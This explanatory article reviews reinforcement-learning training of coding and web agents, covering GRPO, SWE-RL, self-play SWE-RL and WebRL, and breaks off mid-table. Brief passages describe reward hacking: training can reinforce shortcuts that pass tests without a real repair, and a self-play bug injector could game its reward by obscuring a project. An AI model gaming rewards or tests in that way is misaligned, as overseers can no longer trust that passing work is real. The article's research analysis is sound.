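# Reinforcement learning for coding and web agents: what the training reports found

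## How a coding or web agent is trained on success and failure

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model on tasks that it carries out over many steps with tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs the commands it writes and returns their output as text for the model to read. During training, the model attempts each task several times, and a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward that depends on the result. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) so that the text of the better attempts becomes more probable.

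Most early work of this kind used maths problems, where the model gives one answer and gets one mark. Since late 2024, research groups and AI companies have applied the method to agents that repair software and operate websites. These agents get their mark much later. One model in the coding runs in *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averaged 83.7 turns per attempt, where a turn is one message from the model and the response from its tools.

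### A coding episode

An episode, also called a trajectory or rollout, is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final submission. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of one task. It comes from DeepChem, an open-source Python library. A user had shortened a dataset from ten rows to nine and reported on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, that the function giving the dataset's dimensions still returned ten rows.

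The agent starts with this report and a copy of the project from before the repair. It might search the code for the function's name, open the file, and turn the user's example into a short script that reproduces the wrong answer when run. It might then edit the file, run the script again, and perhaps run the project's existing tests. The episode ends when the agent issues a submit command. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and a single command, then reads the command's output.

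After the agent submits its patch (the set of changes to the code), the scoring program runs tests that the agent has not seen. The DeepChem task has one such test. It removes a row and checks that the function returns nine, so it fails on the old code and passes on a correct repair. The reward is 1 if the patch passes and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which scores only the end result, and researchers call it sparse because earlier steps receive no reward. A patch that fails because of one wrong detail gets the same 0 as a nonsensical patch. The DeepChem task lists no regression tests, which check that older features still work, so a patch that broke something else in the library could still get a 1.

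The harness, or scaffold, is the program around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. Golubev and colleagues gave their agent a shell, an editing command, some search utilities and the submit command, and allowed it 40 turns at first and 80 later. *DeepSWE* (2025), a coding agent that Together AI built with a group called Agentica, has a shell, a search tool, a file editor and a command to finish.

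### A web episode

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to use a shop's administration site to find which three products sold best in January 2023. At each step, the agent reads the page as simplified HTML, the markup behind a web page, and responds with one action, such as a click on element 549. To find the answer, it opens the bestseller report from the reports menu, sets the period to a month, types the first and last dates of January, runs the report and reads off three rows.

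The agent then has to stop and give its answer. In *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), an episode ends when the agent takes an exit action or reaches the step limit. One page can fill thousands of tokens, so the harness keeps only the current page in full and replaces earlier pages in the agent's history with a short placeholder.

The reward comes from rules attached to each task. *WebChoreArena* (2025) describes the three checks that WebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents, established. The first compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, the second checks the final web address, and the third inspects the page to see whether the requested change took effect. Text comparison can require an exact match, look for the right answer within the reply, or use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. When no rule can determine success, some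 groups use a judge model, a language model that decides whether the whole episode succeeded. The reward is normally still 1 or 0.

That single digit leaves out much of what the agent did. Gan and colleagues point out that an agent can get a 0 because it never found the relevant page, because it kept clicking after reaching the correct state, or because it gave the right answer in a format that the rule rejects.

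### From eight scores to one update

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, eight in DeepSWE's case and ten in the runs of Golubev and colleagues, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group. The resulting number is the advantage, a measure of how much better or worse an attempt did than expected:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / (std(R) + δ)

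R_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, about 0.331. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. The eight values add up to zero. Other results give other weights:

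| Successes in eight | Mean reward | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore counts for a great deal, and so does a rare failure. (Some developers, Together AI among them, leave out the division by the standard deviation.)

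The algorithm then works through each attempt token by token. For every token it takes the ratio r between the probability that the model now gives to that token and the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. Training pushes up the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

This quantity grows as the token becomes more probable if the advantage is positive, and as it becomes less probable if the advantage is negative. Golubev and colleagues used the clip function in their first stage to limit the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one to between 0.8 and 1.3, so raising the probability of a token from a successful attempt by more than 30% doesn't increase the quantity any further.

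An agent's episode also contains much text that the model did not write, such as file contents, error messages and web pages. In the multi-step form of GRPO, trainers mask this text out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The text stays in the model's context and influences its next action, but *ECHO* (2026) explains that it receives no direct training signal. This is because training makes the model's choices, such as running a command, more or less likely, and the error message that comes back is not one of those choices.

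Every token that remains in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Suppose the successful attempt in the example spent six turns reading an irrelevant file before it found the fault. Those six turns get +2.65, the same as the edit that fixed the bug. If one of the failed attempts located the fault at once but then mishandled an unusual input, its good search gets −0.38. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises GRPO because the shared value does not separate the steps that contributed to success from those that did not. Golubev and colleagues expect noisy and inefficient updates when one estimate covers thousands of tokens.

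Training works despite this because the effects average out over many groups. If the model reads the irrelevant file as often in failed attempts as in successful ones, the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. A step that appears more often in successful attempts becomes more likely overall. When only one attempt in a group succeeds, it takes many groups for the effects of coincidental steps to cancel.

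### When every attempt fails

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. Hou and colleagues call this an all-fail group. The model also learns nothing if all eight succeed, but in that case it can already do the task.

On a task that the model solves 2% of the time, all eight attempts in a group fail about 85% of the time (0.98^8). In nearly all of the other groups, exactly one attempt succeeds, so the update depends heavily on a single episode that happened to succeed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) calls the signal at such low success rates sparse and noisy. The share of all-fail groups drops to 17% at a success rate of 20%, and to less than half of one percent at a success rate of 50%. The problem is therefore worst on hard tasks and at the start of training, when success is rare, as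 *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) notes.

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model, and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues. Its pass@1 was 11.4% and its pass@10 was 31.0%, so it failed all ten attempts on 69% of the issues. If every issue had been equally hard, a pass@1 of 11.4% would have given a pass@10 of about 70%. The successes were concentrated on a minority of issues, and GRPO had almost no successes to reinforce on the rest.

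Many groups therefore begin with a warm start, a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. In imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning, the model learns to reproduce example solutions or demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used 9,460 public demonstrations of web tasks. Golubev and colleagues did this without an outside teacher. They let the untrained model attempt each training task ten times, then trained it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. The model's main weakness had been writing commands in a format that the harness could not read. The warm start raised pass@1 from 11.4% to 20.5% and pass@10 to 43.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 39.0% and 58.4%.

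Hou and colleagues tested the combination more directly, giving every method the same 3,200 tasks and repeating each training run three times. Their weaker model, which had already had a short round of training on the tool format, started at 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified. It reached 15.9% with reinforcement learning alone, 21.5% with imitation of a larger model's successful attempts, and 24.4% with imitation followed by reinforcement learning. A newer model that started at 53.2% reached 58.4%, 57.9% and 59.9% with the same three methods. Imitation before reinforcement learning therefore added 8.5 points over reinforcement learning alone for the weaker model and 1.5 points for the newer one. A larger gain for the weaker model is expected, because a model that seldom succeeds produces more groups in which every attempt fails. However, the methods were not given equal compute, and the combined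 method used more than reinforcement learning alone.

### The two benchmarks and their present standing

The early reports nearly all measure coding agents on SWE-bench Verified and web agents on WebArena-Lite.

SWE-bench Verified takes its issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with tests that fail before the repair and pass after it, and with regression tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned version of an older one, after 93 software developers screened 1,699 samples for unfair tests and vague descriptions. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved 33.2% of the issues.

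The benchmark is no longer accepted as a measure of the best models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 issues, or one in six of the whole benchmark, and it is a minimum because the other 362 were not re-examined. Some tests were too narrow, such as one set that imports a function by a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. Other tests were too wide and checked for fixes that were not requested in the description.

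The same audit found that models had already seen some of the answers. OpenAI used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's issues. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the issue in at least some cases. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark for faulty tasks too.

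The research institute Epoch AI now labels the *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own test results, "Flawed". It had earlier estimated the benchmark's error rate at 5–10%. Epoch AI also notes that scores rose significantly when it overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026. A difference between two developers' scores can therefore reflect differences in their harnesses.

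Passing the tests is a modest standard. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, paid four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review patches that the automatic grader had marked correct. The maintainers would not have merged many of these patches.

These faults matter less for the early training reports than for a ranking of the newest models. The reports mostly describe models that scored between 10% and 45%, far below the ceiling set by the broken issues. They also compare a model with itself before and after training, and a broken test lowers both scores. Exposure to the answers is harder to dismiss, since a model might have seen the fixes before training began and learned during training to make better use of them. OpenAI did not check for this exposure in the open models that most of the early reports used.

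WebArena-Lite consists of 165 checked tasks on self-hosted copies of five kinds of website: a discussion forum, a code-hosting site, a shop, the shop's administration pages and a map. Wei and colleagues trained on WebArena's other 647 tasks, which use the same websites, so a high score can reflect familiarity with these sites. Each task counts for 0.6 percentage points, and at a success rate near 40% the sampling error is close to 4 points, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

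Its scoring rules also fail some runs that succeeded. Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, through all 165 tasks under four set-ups and had people review every run that the rules had failed. The reviewers found 9 to 14 successes per set-up among these runs, which raised the success rates by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. They did not recheck the runs that had passed, so the audit could only raise the scores. The harness can also affect the score. In the same study, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model went from 23 solved tasks to 31 when the harness began to check the effect of each action and keep a written record of progress, with no change to the model's weights. Some newer studies, such as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), use WebArena-Verified, a version with audited tasks and fixed scoring rules.

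### What "emergent" means, and what can count as evidence

Together AI reports that DeepSWE, trained by reinforcement learning without a warm start, learned to consider unusual inputs when fixing a bug and to look for the project's existing tests to avoid breaking them. It also used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning on a step where it had to locate a fault, and 100 to 200 on a step such as a file search. The company calls these behaviours emergent and describes its examples as anecdotal. In the training reports, a behaviour is emergent if the model was not shown it in demonstrations and the reward did not score it directly.

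The shared advantage explains how such behaviour can arise without being rewarded directly. If attempts that include a test run succeed more often, GRPO makes test runs more probable, along with everything else in those attempts. In the same way, it strengthens shortcuts that pass the tests without a real repair. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure.

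The definition leaves out the prompt, which matters because it can ask for the behaviour directly. Golubev and colleagues instruct their agent to write a script that reproduces the error, run it again after the repair, think about edge cases and check that existing tests pass. An agent that does these things is following instructions, and training may only have made it more dependable. They collected the warm-start attempts from a model whose prompt also included a worked example and a checklist with the same points, so the agent could also have learned these habits by imitation. The reward matters too, because theirs subtracts a penalty for episodes of more than ten steps, so a trend towards shorter episodes would be something they had directly rewarded.

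Evidence about trained behaviour comes in five kinds, and they support claims of different strength.

- Comparisons with a control arm train the same starting model in two or more ways on the same tasks, as Hou and colleagues did. They can show that reinforcement learning caused a difference, provided that data and computing effort are comparable.
- Before-and-after runs follow one model through training. They establish that its score or habits changed, but the change could also come from longer context, a better format or simply more practice of any sort.
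- Developers' own reports on their commercial models cover the largest training runs. Outsiders usually cannot repeat the work, and the developer chooses what to disclose.
- Audits read what agents did, episode by episode. They can catch a false success or a missed one and count how often a behaviour occurs. Its cause is harder to establish, because an audit of a finished model has no untrained twin to set beside it unless the auditors test one.
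- Tests outside the training tasks look for transfer, meaning improvement, or any change in behaviour, on tasks unlike those used in training. Without them, a web agent that has mastered five websites and one that has learned to use websites in general can have the same score.

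## SWE-RL: reinforcement learning against imitation on the same bug fixes

In February 2025, researchers at Meta published SWE-RL, a method for training a language model by reinforcement learning on bug fixes from public software projects. They also trained the same starting model to imitate these fixes, which made the study an early controlled comparison of the two approaches. The team reported that reinforcement learning produced better repairs than imitation, new reasoning habits, and gains on tasks unrelated to repair. The paper's tables support the advantage in repair but give weaker support to the claim about general reasoning. They also suggest that much of the improvement over the starting model came from learning to write answers in the required format.

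### One long answer, with no tools

The training data came from about 273,000 GitHub pull requests, selected because they fixed a reported bug. A pull request is a proposed code change that a project's maintainers review before accepting. In each training task, the model receives the bug report and the full contents of the relevant files, including some that the developer didn't change. If the model saw only files that needed changes, it could learn to edit every file it is given.

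SWE-RL started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Each episode is a single turn, in which the model reasons at length and then writes its edits, quoting the lines to replace and giving the new ones. It can't open another file, run the code or see the result of a test, all of which Together AI's DeepSWE agent can do. SWE-RL is therefore a precursor to full agentic training.

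GRPO training ran for 1,600 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, or 512 answers per step and about 819,000 over the run.

The reward is −1 if the answer breaks the required format. Otherwise it is the textual similarity between the model's patch and the developer's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure comes from Python's standard library:

similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of characters in matching stretches of the two texts, and T is the total number of characters in both. Identical texts score 1, and texts with nothing in common score 0.

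This reward is easy to compute because it requires only the two patches, while running tests requires a working copy of each project with all its dependencies installed. However, text similarity does not measure whether code is correct. Suppose the developer's repair is the line "return n >= 0". The line "return n > 0" gives the wrong result when n is zero but scores 0.96, while "return not n < 0" is correct and scores about 0.76.

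The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists this as a recurring failure in the design of such rewards. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared SWE-RL's text-similarity reward with one in which a language model judges whether two patches have the same meaning. The model-judged reward worked better, and they found text similarity unreliable below 0.5. SWE-RL's reward can still teach repair because errors like the one at zero are a minority. On average, a patch that changes the right lines in roughly the right way resembles the developer's patch more than one that edits the wrong function does.

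### Why exact matching stayed near zero

The team also trained a version with a stricter reward. A badly formatted answer still got −1, but a well-formatted one got 1 only if it matched the developer's patch exactly, and 0 otherwise. The average reward in this run rose to about zero and stayed there.

Most bugs have many possible fixes. Even two developers who choose the same repair may name a variable differently or put a check one line higher, and an exact comparison then gives 0. Among sixteen well-formatted answers to one problem, usually none will match the exact text, so all sixteen get 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This happens more often as the model's formatting improves. While some answers in a group are malformed and get −1, GRPO can still teach the model the format. Once nearly all are well formed, the model can learn only from a rare exact match.

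Graded similarity avoids this. If none of the sixteen patches repairs the bug but their similarities range from 0.2 to 0.6, those near 0.6 get a positive advantage and those near 0.2 get a negative one. The model therefore learns something from a problem it cannot yet solve.

### How the model reached 41.0%

The trained model solved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, which the team described as the best reported result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The score also depended on a fixed pipeline and a large number of samples. For each issue, the pipeline had the model pick the files to edit, write 500 candidate patches, and write tests that reproduce the bug. Although no tests ran during training, the pipeline ran these tests and some of the project's existing ones, and used the results to choose one patch to submit.

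The system solved 33.6% of issues with 20 patches per issue and 40.0% with 160. Going from 160 to 500 patches added one point. Golubev and colleagues' agent reached 39.0% at pass@1, meaning one attempt per issue, so the two scores don't show which model is better at repair. In December 2025, Wang and colleagues reported 43.1% from single attempts by a 14-billion-parameter model using a similar pipeline. They had first trained that model to imitate much larger ones, so its higher score is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does on its own.

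### Better repair or better formatting?

To compare the training methods without the pipeline, the team gave each model the files the developer had edited and took one patch per issue, without using tests to select it. The imitation model had learned from worked solutions built from pull requests, mixed with Meta's own data for coding and general instructions. The last column below shows the share of issues solved divided by the share of answers in the correct format.

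| Model | Correct format | Issues solved | Solved, as a share of correctly formatted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one answer | 12.2% | 5.4% | 44% |
| Starting model, vote over 20 answers | 44.6% | 16.6% | 37% |
| Imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, graded similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% | 36% |

Reinforcement learning with graded similarity raised the solve rate on 500 issues from 5.4% to 34.8%. The starting model produced correctly formatted answers for only 61 issues, and 27 of those (44%) solved the issue. After training, the model produced correctly formatted answers for 478 issues, and 174 of those (36%) solved the issue. If the starting model had formatted its answers correctly as often as the trained model and kept its 44% success rate, it would have solved about 42% of all issues, more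 than the trained model did.

That calculation shows how large the effect of formatting could be, but it doesn't rule out that the model also got better at repair. The format requires the model to copy exactly the lines it wants to replace, which is easiest when the edit is short and in one place. Such bugs are also likely to be easier to fix, so the starting model's 61 usable answers probably overrepresent easy issues, while the trained model's 478 cover nearly the whole benchmark, including its hard issues. In the row with 20 answers, the starting model's usable answers grew from 61 issues to 223, and the share that were correct fell from 44% to 37%, even though a majority vote should have helped. A fair test would compare the two models on the same 61 issues, or repair the formatting of the starting model's other answers before running the tests.

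The exact-match run gives a better estimate because it covers the same 500 issues with nearly the same rate of correct formatting. Its reward rarely identified a good repair, so the model could mostly learn only the format from it. The solve rate still rose from 5.4% to 29.0%, a gain of 23.6 points, compared with 29.4 points for graded similarity. This suggests that about four-fifths of the improvement from graded similarity came from the model learning to correctly format repairs it could already find. The share is approximate because exact matches do occur on small patches, so the model could also have learned some repair in this run, and because each row rests on a single training run.

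The remaining difference is the best evidence that reinforcement learning improved repair itself. The graded reward beat imitation by 5.2 points, or 26 issues, and the exact-match reward by 5.8 points, with almost equal rates of correct formatting. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual standard error for a paired comparison on this benchmark as about 2 points. The gap over imitation is about two and a half times that, so chance in the evaluation is unlikely to explain it, though chance in the training is harder to rule out without repeated runs.

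Hou and colleagues found the reverse for their weaker model, which gained more from imitation than from reinforcement learning alone. The rewards may be part of the reason, since theirs was pass-or-fail, while a model could still learn from SWE-RL's graded reward when every attempt failed. The imitation data also differed, as Hou and colleagues used a larger model's successful attempts.

### Reflection, alternatives and smaller problems

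The team reports that, in its reasoning, the trained model rechecks and corrects its assumptions, weighs alternative solutions before choosing one, and splits problems into smaller parts. These habits fit the definition of emergent behaviour given earlier, because the reward scored only the final patch and this model had no demonstrations to copy during training.

The evidence for these habits is a set of excerpts that the team selected. The excerpts can show that the trained model sometimes reasons this way, but not that it does so more often than the starting model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained extensively to reason and follow instructions. The team did not publish counts of these habits in the starting, imitation and trained models on the same problems, or test whether answers with more reflection contained better patches. So the habits may have helped the model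 earn its reward, or they may only have become more visible as its answers grew longer.

### Gains on other tasks

The team's more surprising claim is that training on bug fixes improved five other kinds of task, while imitation made performance on them worse on average. It tested the three models on these benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Task | Starting model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
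| HumanEval+ | Write a short function | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instructions | Use software libraries | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion | Use software libraries | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
| CRUXEval, input | Work out what input gave an output | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, output | Work out what a function returns | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict | Solve competition problems | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
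| MATH, lenient | Same problems, looser marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU | Answer questions on academic subjects | 86.49 | 85.26 | 86.82 |

Library use is one of the five, but neither BigCodeBench-Hard score changed. MMLU rose by 0.33 points. HumanEval+ rose by 3.7 points, or six of its 164 problems, which is close to the sampling error of a test that small.

On MATH, most of the gain from reinforcement learning under strict marking came from better answer formatting. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the prescribed form, while lenient marking also accepts a correct answer written another way. The starting model scored 7.7 points lower under strict marking than under lenient marking, and after reinforcement learning the two scores were the same. So of the 10.5 points gained under strict marking, 7.7 came from formatting and 2.8 from getting more answers right. The imitation model's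 strict score fell by 9.2 points while its lenient score rose by 0.8, so it was no worse at mathematics but much worse at following the answer format.

Other work on reinforcement learning for mathematics has found the same pattern. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, gained 13 points on a 500-problem version of MATH under strict marking and 3 points under lenient marking. The paper concludes that mainly format carried over. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) compared rewarding correct answers with rewarding format alone, and found that in the first 15 steps both mainly taught the model how to lay out its answers. Those models had practised the kind of answer they were later tested on, whereas SWE-RL's model had practised writing patches. Its better formatting on MATH therefore suggests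 that the −1 penalty made it more careful about output instructions in general, which is useful but different from better reasoning.

Reinforcement learning produced its largest gains on CRUXEval under either kind of marking, with 11.1 points on inputs and 13.6 on outputs. Imitation produced most of the same improvement, with gains of 7.9 and 13.2 points. The two trained models' output scores differ by three questions out of 800. Training on bug fixes therefore seems to have helped the model trace what code does, but most of that improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning.

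Whether imitation made the model worse on average also depends on how MATH is marked. With the five kinds of task weighted equally, the imitation model loses 1.3 points under strict marking and gains 0.7 under lenient marking. The reinforcement-learning model gains 5.4 and 3.8 points respectively. It did not score below the starting model on any kind of task, while imitation lowered the scores for short functions, library use and academic questions. The table is better evidence that reinforcement learning preserved the model's existing abilities than that it created a general reasoning skill.

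### Self-play with tools and tests

SWE-RL acknowledges several limitations. Rewarding textual similarity to the developer's fix can discourage a correct repair that looks different. The pipeline chose which files to edit from little more than their names and locations. Because it divided the work into fixed stages, the model could not learn from the results of its own actions. The best score also required a very large number of samples.

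Self-play SWE-RL, a method from Wei, Sun and colleagues, addresses all of these. One model plays two roles, each with a command line and a file editor. As the bug injector, the model explores a working project, finds out how to run its tests, breaks the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. As the solver, it starts from the broken project and is given the removed tests as its task description. The solver gets a reward of +1 if its repair passes all the specified tests and −1 otherwise.

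Automatic checks reject a bug if it doesn't make tests fail or if it includes changes that don't affect the tests. Before scoring a repair, the training program restores the original test files, so the solver can't succeed by editing them. It also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could otherwise find the original code. Some failed repairs become new starting points, and the solver has to fix both the injected bug and the faulty attempt.

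The injector's reward depends on s, the share of solver attempts that succeed, usually out of eight. A bug that fails the checks gets −1, and one that every attempt or no attempt solves gets −0.8. Otherwise the reward is

1 − 1.8 × s

The injector gets 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds and −0.575 if seven do. The formula is meant to produce bugs that are hard but solvable, which GRPO can learn from. But a simpler reward that checked only whether the bug was valid worked almost as well, and the group suggests that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to guide the injector.

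The starting model was a version of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta, saved before its reinforcement learning stage. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, with one attempt per issue. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary English, and the solver's self-play tasks had included no such descriptions.

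The group also trained a control with the same starting model, projects and training settings, but with bug reports and tests that people had written or checked. Self-play scored higher than the control throughout training on both benchmarks. The gains of 10.4 and 7.8 points are relative to the starting model, so they overstate self-play's advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning.

In further runs, training only the injector made the model worse at repair, and training only the solver, on bugs saved from earlier self-play, was less effective than training both. When the injector's prompt simply asked for bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, and the solver learned least from them. The solver learned most when the injector alternated between deleting substantial pieces of code and undoing past changes from the project's history.

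Self-play SWE-RL and its control arm both had tools, ran tests and made one attempt per issue, so self-play is not what removed the original's limitations. Meta had already used reinforcement learning in multi-turn software environments for the finished Code World Model, as *CWM* (2025) describes. The starting model, the tools and the reward all changed between the two SWE-RL studies, so comparing their scores can't show which limitation had held the original back. The later study also reports only software benchmarks, while the original included tests on mathematics and general knowledge.

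Self-play also brings a new problem. In a theoretical analysis, Wei, Sun and colleagues note that the injector could maximise its reward without teaching the solver anything. Its reward is highest when the solver succeeds in about one attempt in five. The injector could reach that rate by inserting code that fails at random and then obscuring the whole project so thoroughly that the solver can't find the change. It could also keep producing one narrow type of bug and adjust only its difficulty. The group does not report that its model did either. As precautions, it recommends drawing on a large and varied set of real projects and stopping self-play before the injector moves far from its original instructions.

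## WebRL and WebAgent-R1: training methods compared on the same websites

A web agent sees a new page after every action, unlike SWE-RL's model, which wrote a single answer and never saw its effect. A wrong click early on can ruin the rest of the episode. Two studies trained open models as web agents by reinforcement learning and tested them on WebArena-Lite. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with imitation and three other methods, using the same starting models. The paper came from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI and was first released in November 2024. *WebAgent-R1*, which Wei and colleagues released in May 2025, replaces most of WebRL's components with a simple rule-based reward. It also tested how the model's preparation affects later training.

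In both studies, the agents trained with reinforcement learning solved many more tasks than the models trained by imitation. The published ranking of the two methods, 44.8% for WebAgent-R1 and 42.4% for WebRL, is much less certain, partly because the WebAgent-R1 run probably started from WebRL's finished model.

### New tasks from failed ones

WebArena-Lite comes with 1,186 training examples, each with an instruction, a recorded solution and a scoring rule. The benchmark's developers wrote scripts that solve each type of task, then ran them on the websites to produce the recordings. WebRL first trains a model to imitate these recordings. The model then attempts the training instructions itself, and the ones it fails go into a pool.

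Reinforcement learning follows in eight phases. In each phase, GPT-4o receives some of the failed tasks as examples and writes new tasks for the same website. It is instructed to keep the difficulty similar, add variety, and reuse the names of places, users and products from the examples so that the new tasks refer to things that exist on the site.

One early task was to find order quantities in the shop's bestseller report for October 2022, "for the year". A similar task in the next phase was to find January's figures, with an explicit instruction to set the report's interval to yearly. Qi and colleagues report that the agent could complete this clearer version and that the practice helped it with the original. Other new tasks were harder than the ones they came from, such as comparing the largest pending order with the largest completed one.

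Two filters then remove unsuitable tasks. The first uses a critic, a separate network that estimates the agent's chance of success from the instruction and the current page. WebRL keeps a task if the critic's score on the opening page is between 0.05 and 0.75, which excludes tasks that the agent nearly always fails or already does well. In the second filter, GPT-4o checks each task against written rules about what the five websites allow and rejects the impossible ones. Each phase uses 500 tasks that pass both filters, for a total of 4,000 over the run.

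### Scoring an attempt and the steps within it

The generated tasks have no scoring rules, so WebRL needs a judge model. Qi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the judge, using 12,200 attempts that WebArena-Lite's rules had labelled. The judge reads the instruction, the list of actions and the HTML of the final page. The reward is 1 if the judge gives "yes" a higher probability than "no", and 0 otherwise.

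The judge agreed with the benchmark's rules on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks, and with human labels on 79.4% of a separate sample of 100 attempts. GPT-4, given the same information, agreed on 71.9% and 71.2%, respectively.

When most attempts fail, a judge that is wrong 20% of the time can make more than 20% of the rewarded attempts false successes. For example, if 30 of 100 attempts succeed and the judge is wrong about 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, it accepts 24 successes and 14 failures, so 37% of the attempts it rewards are failures. The real share depends on how the errors divide between successes and failures, and the paper gives only overall accuracy. These errors can make training less effective, but they can't directly inflate the reported results, because the final test uses WebArena-Lite's own rules.

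WebRL also tries to separate good steps from bad ones within an attempt. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, whereas WebRL calculates one for each action from the critic's estimates. If V is the estimated chance of success before the action, V′ the estimate after it, and R the final reward, then the advantage of any action before the last is

A = ½ (V′ − V) + ½ (R − V)

Suppose a click raises the estimated chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6, but the agent later makes a mistake and the attempt fails. The click gets ½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.2, or +0.1, so training still encourages it. If the mistake lowers the estimate back to 0.2, it gets −½ × 0.4 − ½ × 0.6, or −0.5. GRPO would give both actions the same negative value. This example leaves out the 10% per-step discount that the experiments applied to later rewards. The correction depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic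 learns from the same imperfect rewards.

### Limiting drift and replaying past successes

Because each phase brings different tasks, an agent can forget earlier skills as it learns new ones. WebRL therefore penalises it for moving too far from the model that finished the previous phase. For each action, training minimises

( β × log(p_new / p_old) − A )²

Here p_old is the probability the previous phase's model gave the action, p_new is the probability the current model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The expression is zero when p_new equals p_old multiplied by e^(A/β). With β at 1, the useful click in the example should become about 11% more probable, and the mistake about 39% less probable. With β at 0.01, the target for the click would be about 22,000 times its old probability, so the penalty would barely limit the change. In single-phase tests, a β of 0.01 worsened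 the agent's performance.

The other protection is a replay buffer, a store of successful attempts from earlier phases. Before each round of training, WebRL uses the current model to score the stored actions and reuses those with an average probability per token between 0.5 and 0.95. This excludes actions that are too predictable or too unfamiliar to the model. In a first-phase test, this selection gave a success rate of 31.5%, compared with 29.1% for replaying everything, a difference of only four tasks. Replaying only the unfamiliar actions gave 23.0%, which is 14 tasks fewer than the chosen range and clearer evidence that selection matters.

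Storing failed attempts along with successful ones made progress slower and more erratic. Qi and colleagues attribute this to correct steps in old failed attempts, which can receive a negative advantage because the attempt as a whole received no reward.

### WebRL against imitation, AWR and DigiRL

The study compares WebRL with four other ways to train the same models. Imitation uses only the recorded demonstrations, and the other three methods start from the imitation model. Filtered imitation copies the agent's own better attempts. AWR, or advantage-weighted regression, also copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a high advantage, and it never directly makes a bad action less likely. DigiRL, a method from earlier work on agents that operate devices, combines AWR with fresh attempts, a replay buffer and estimates of which tasks and steps are worth learning from.

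| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Tasks solved | GLM-4-9B | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 8 | 6.1% | 10 |
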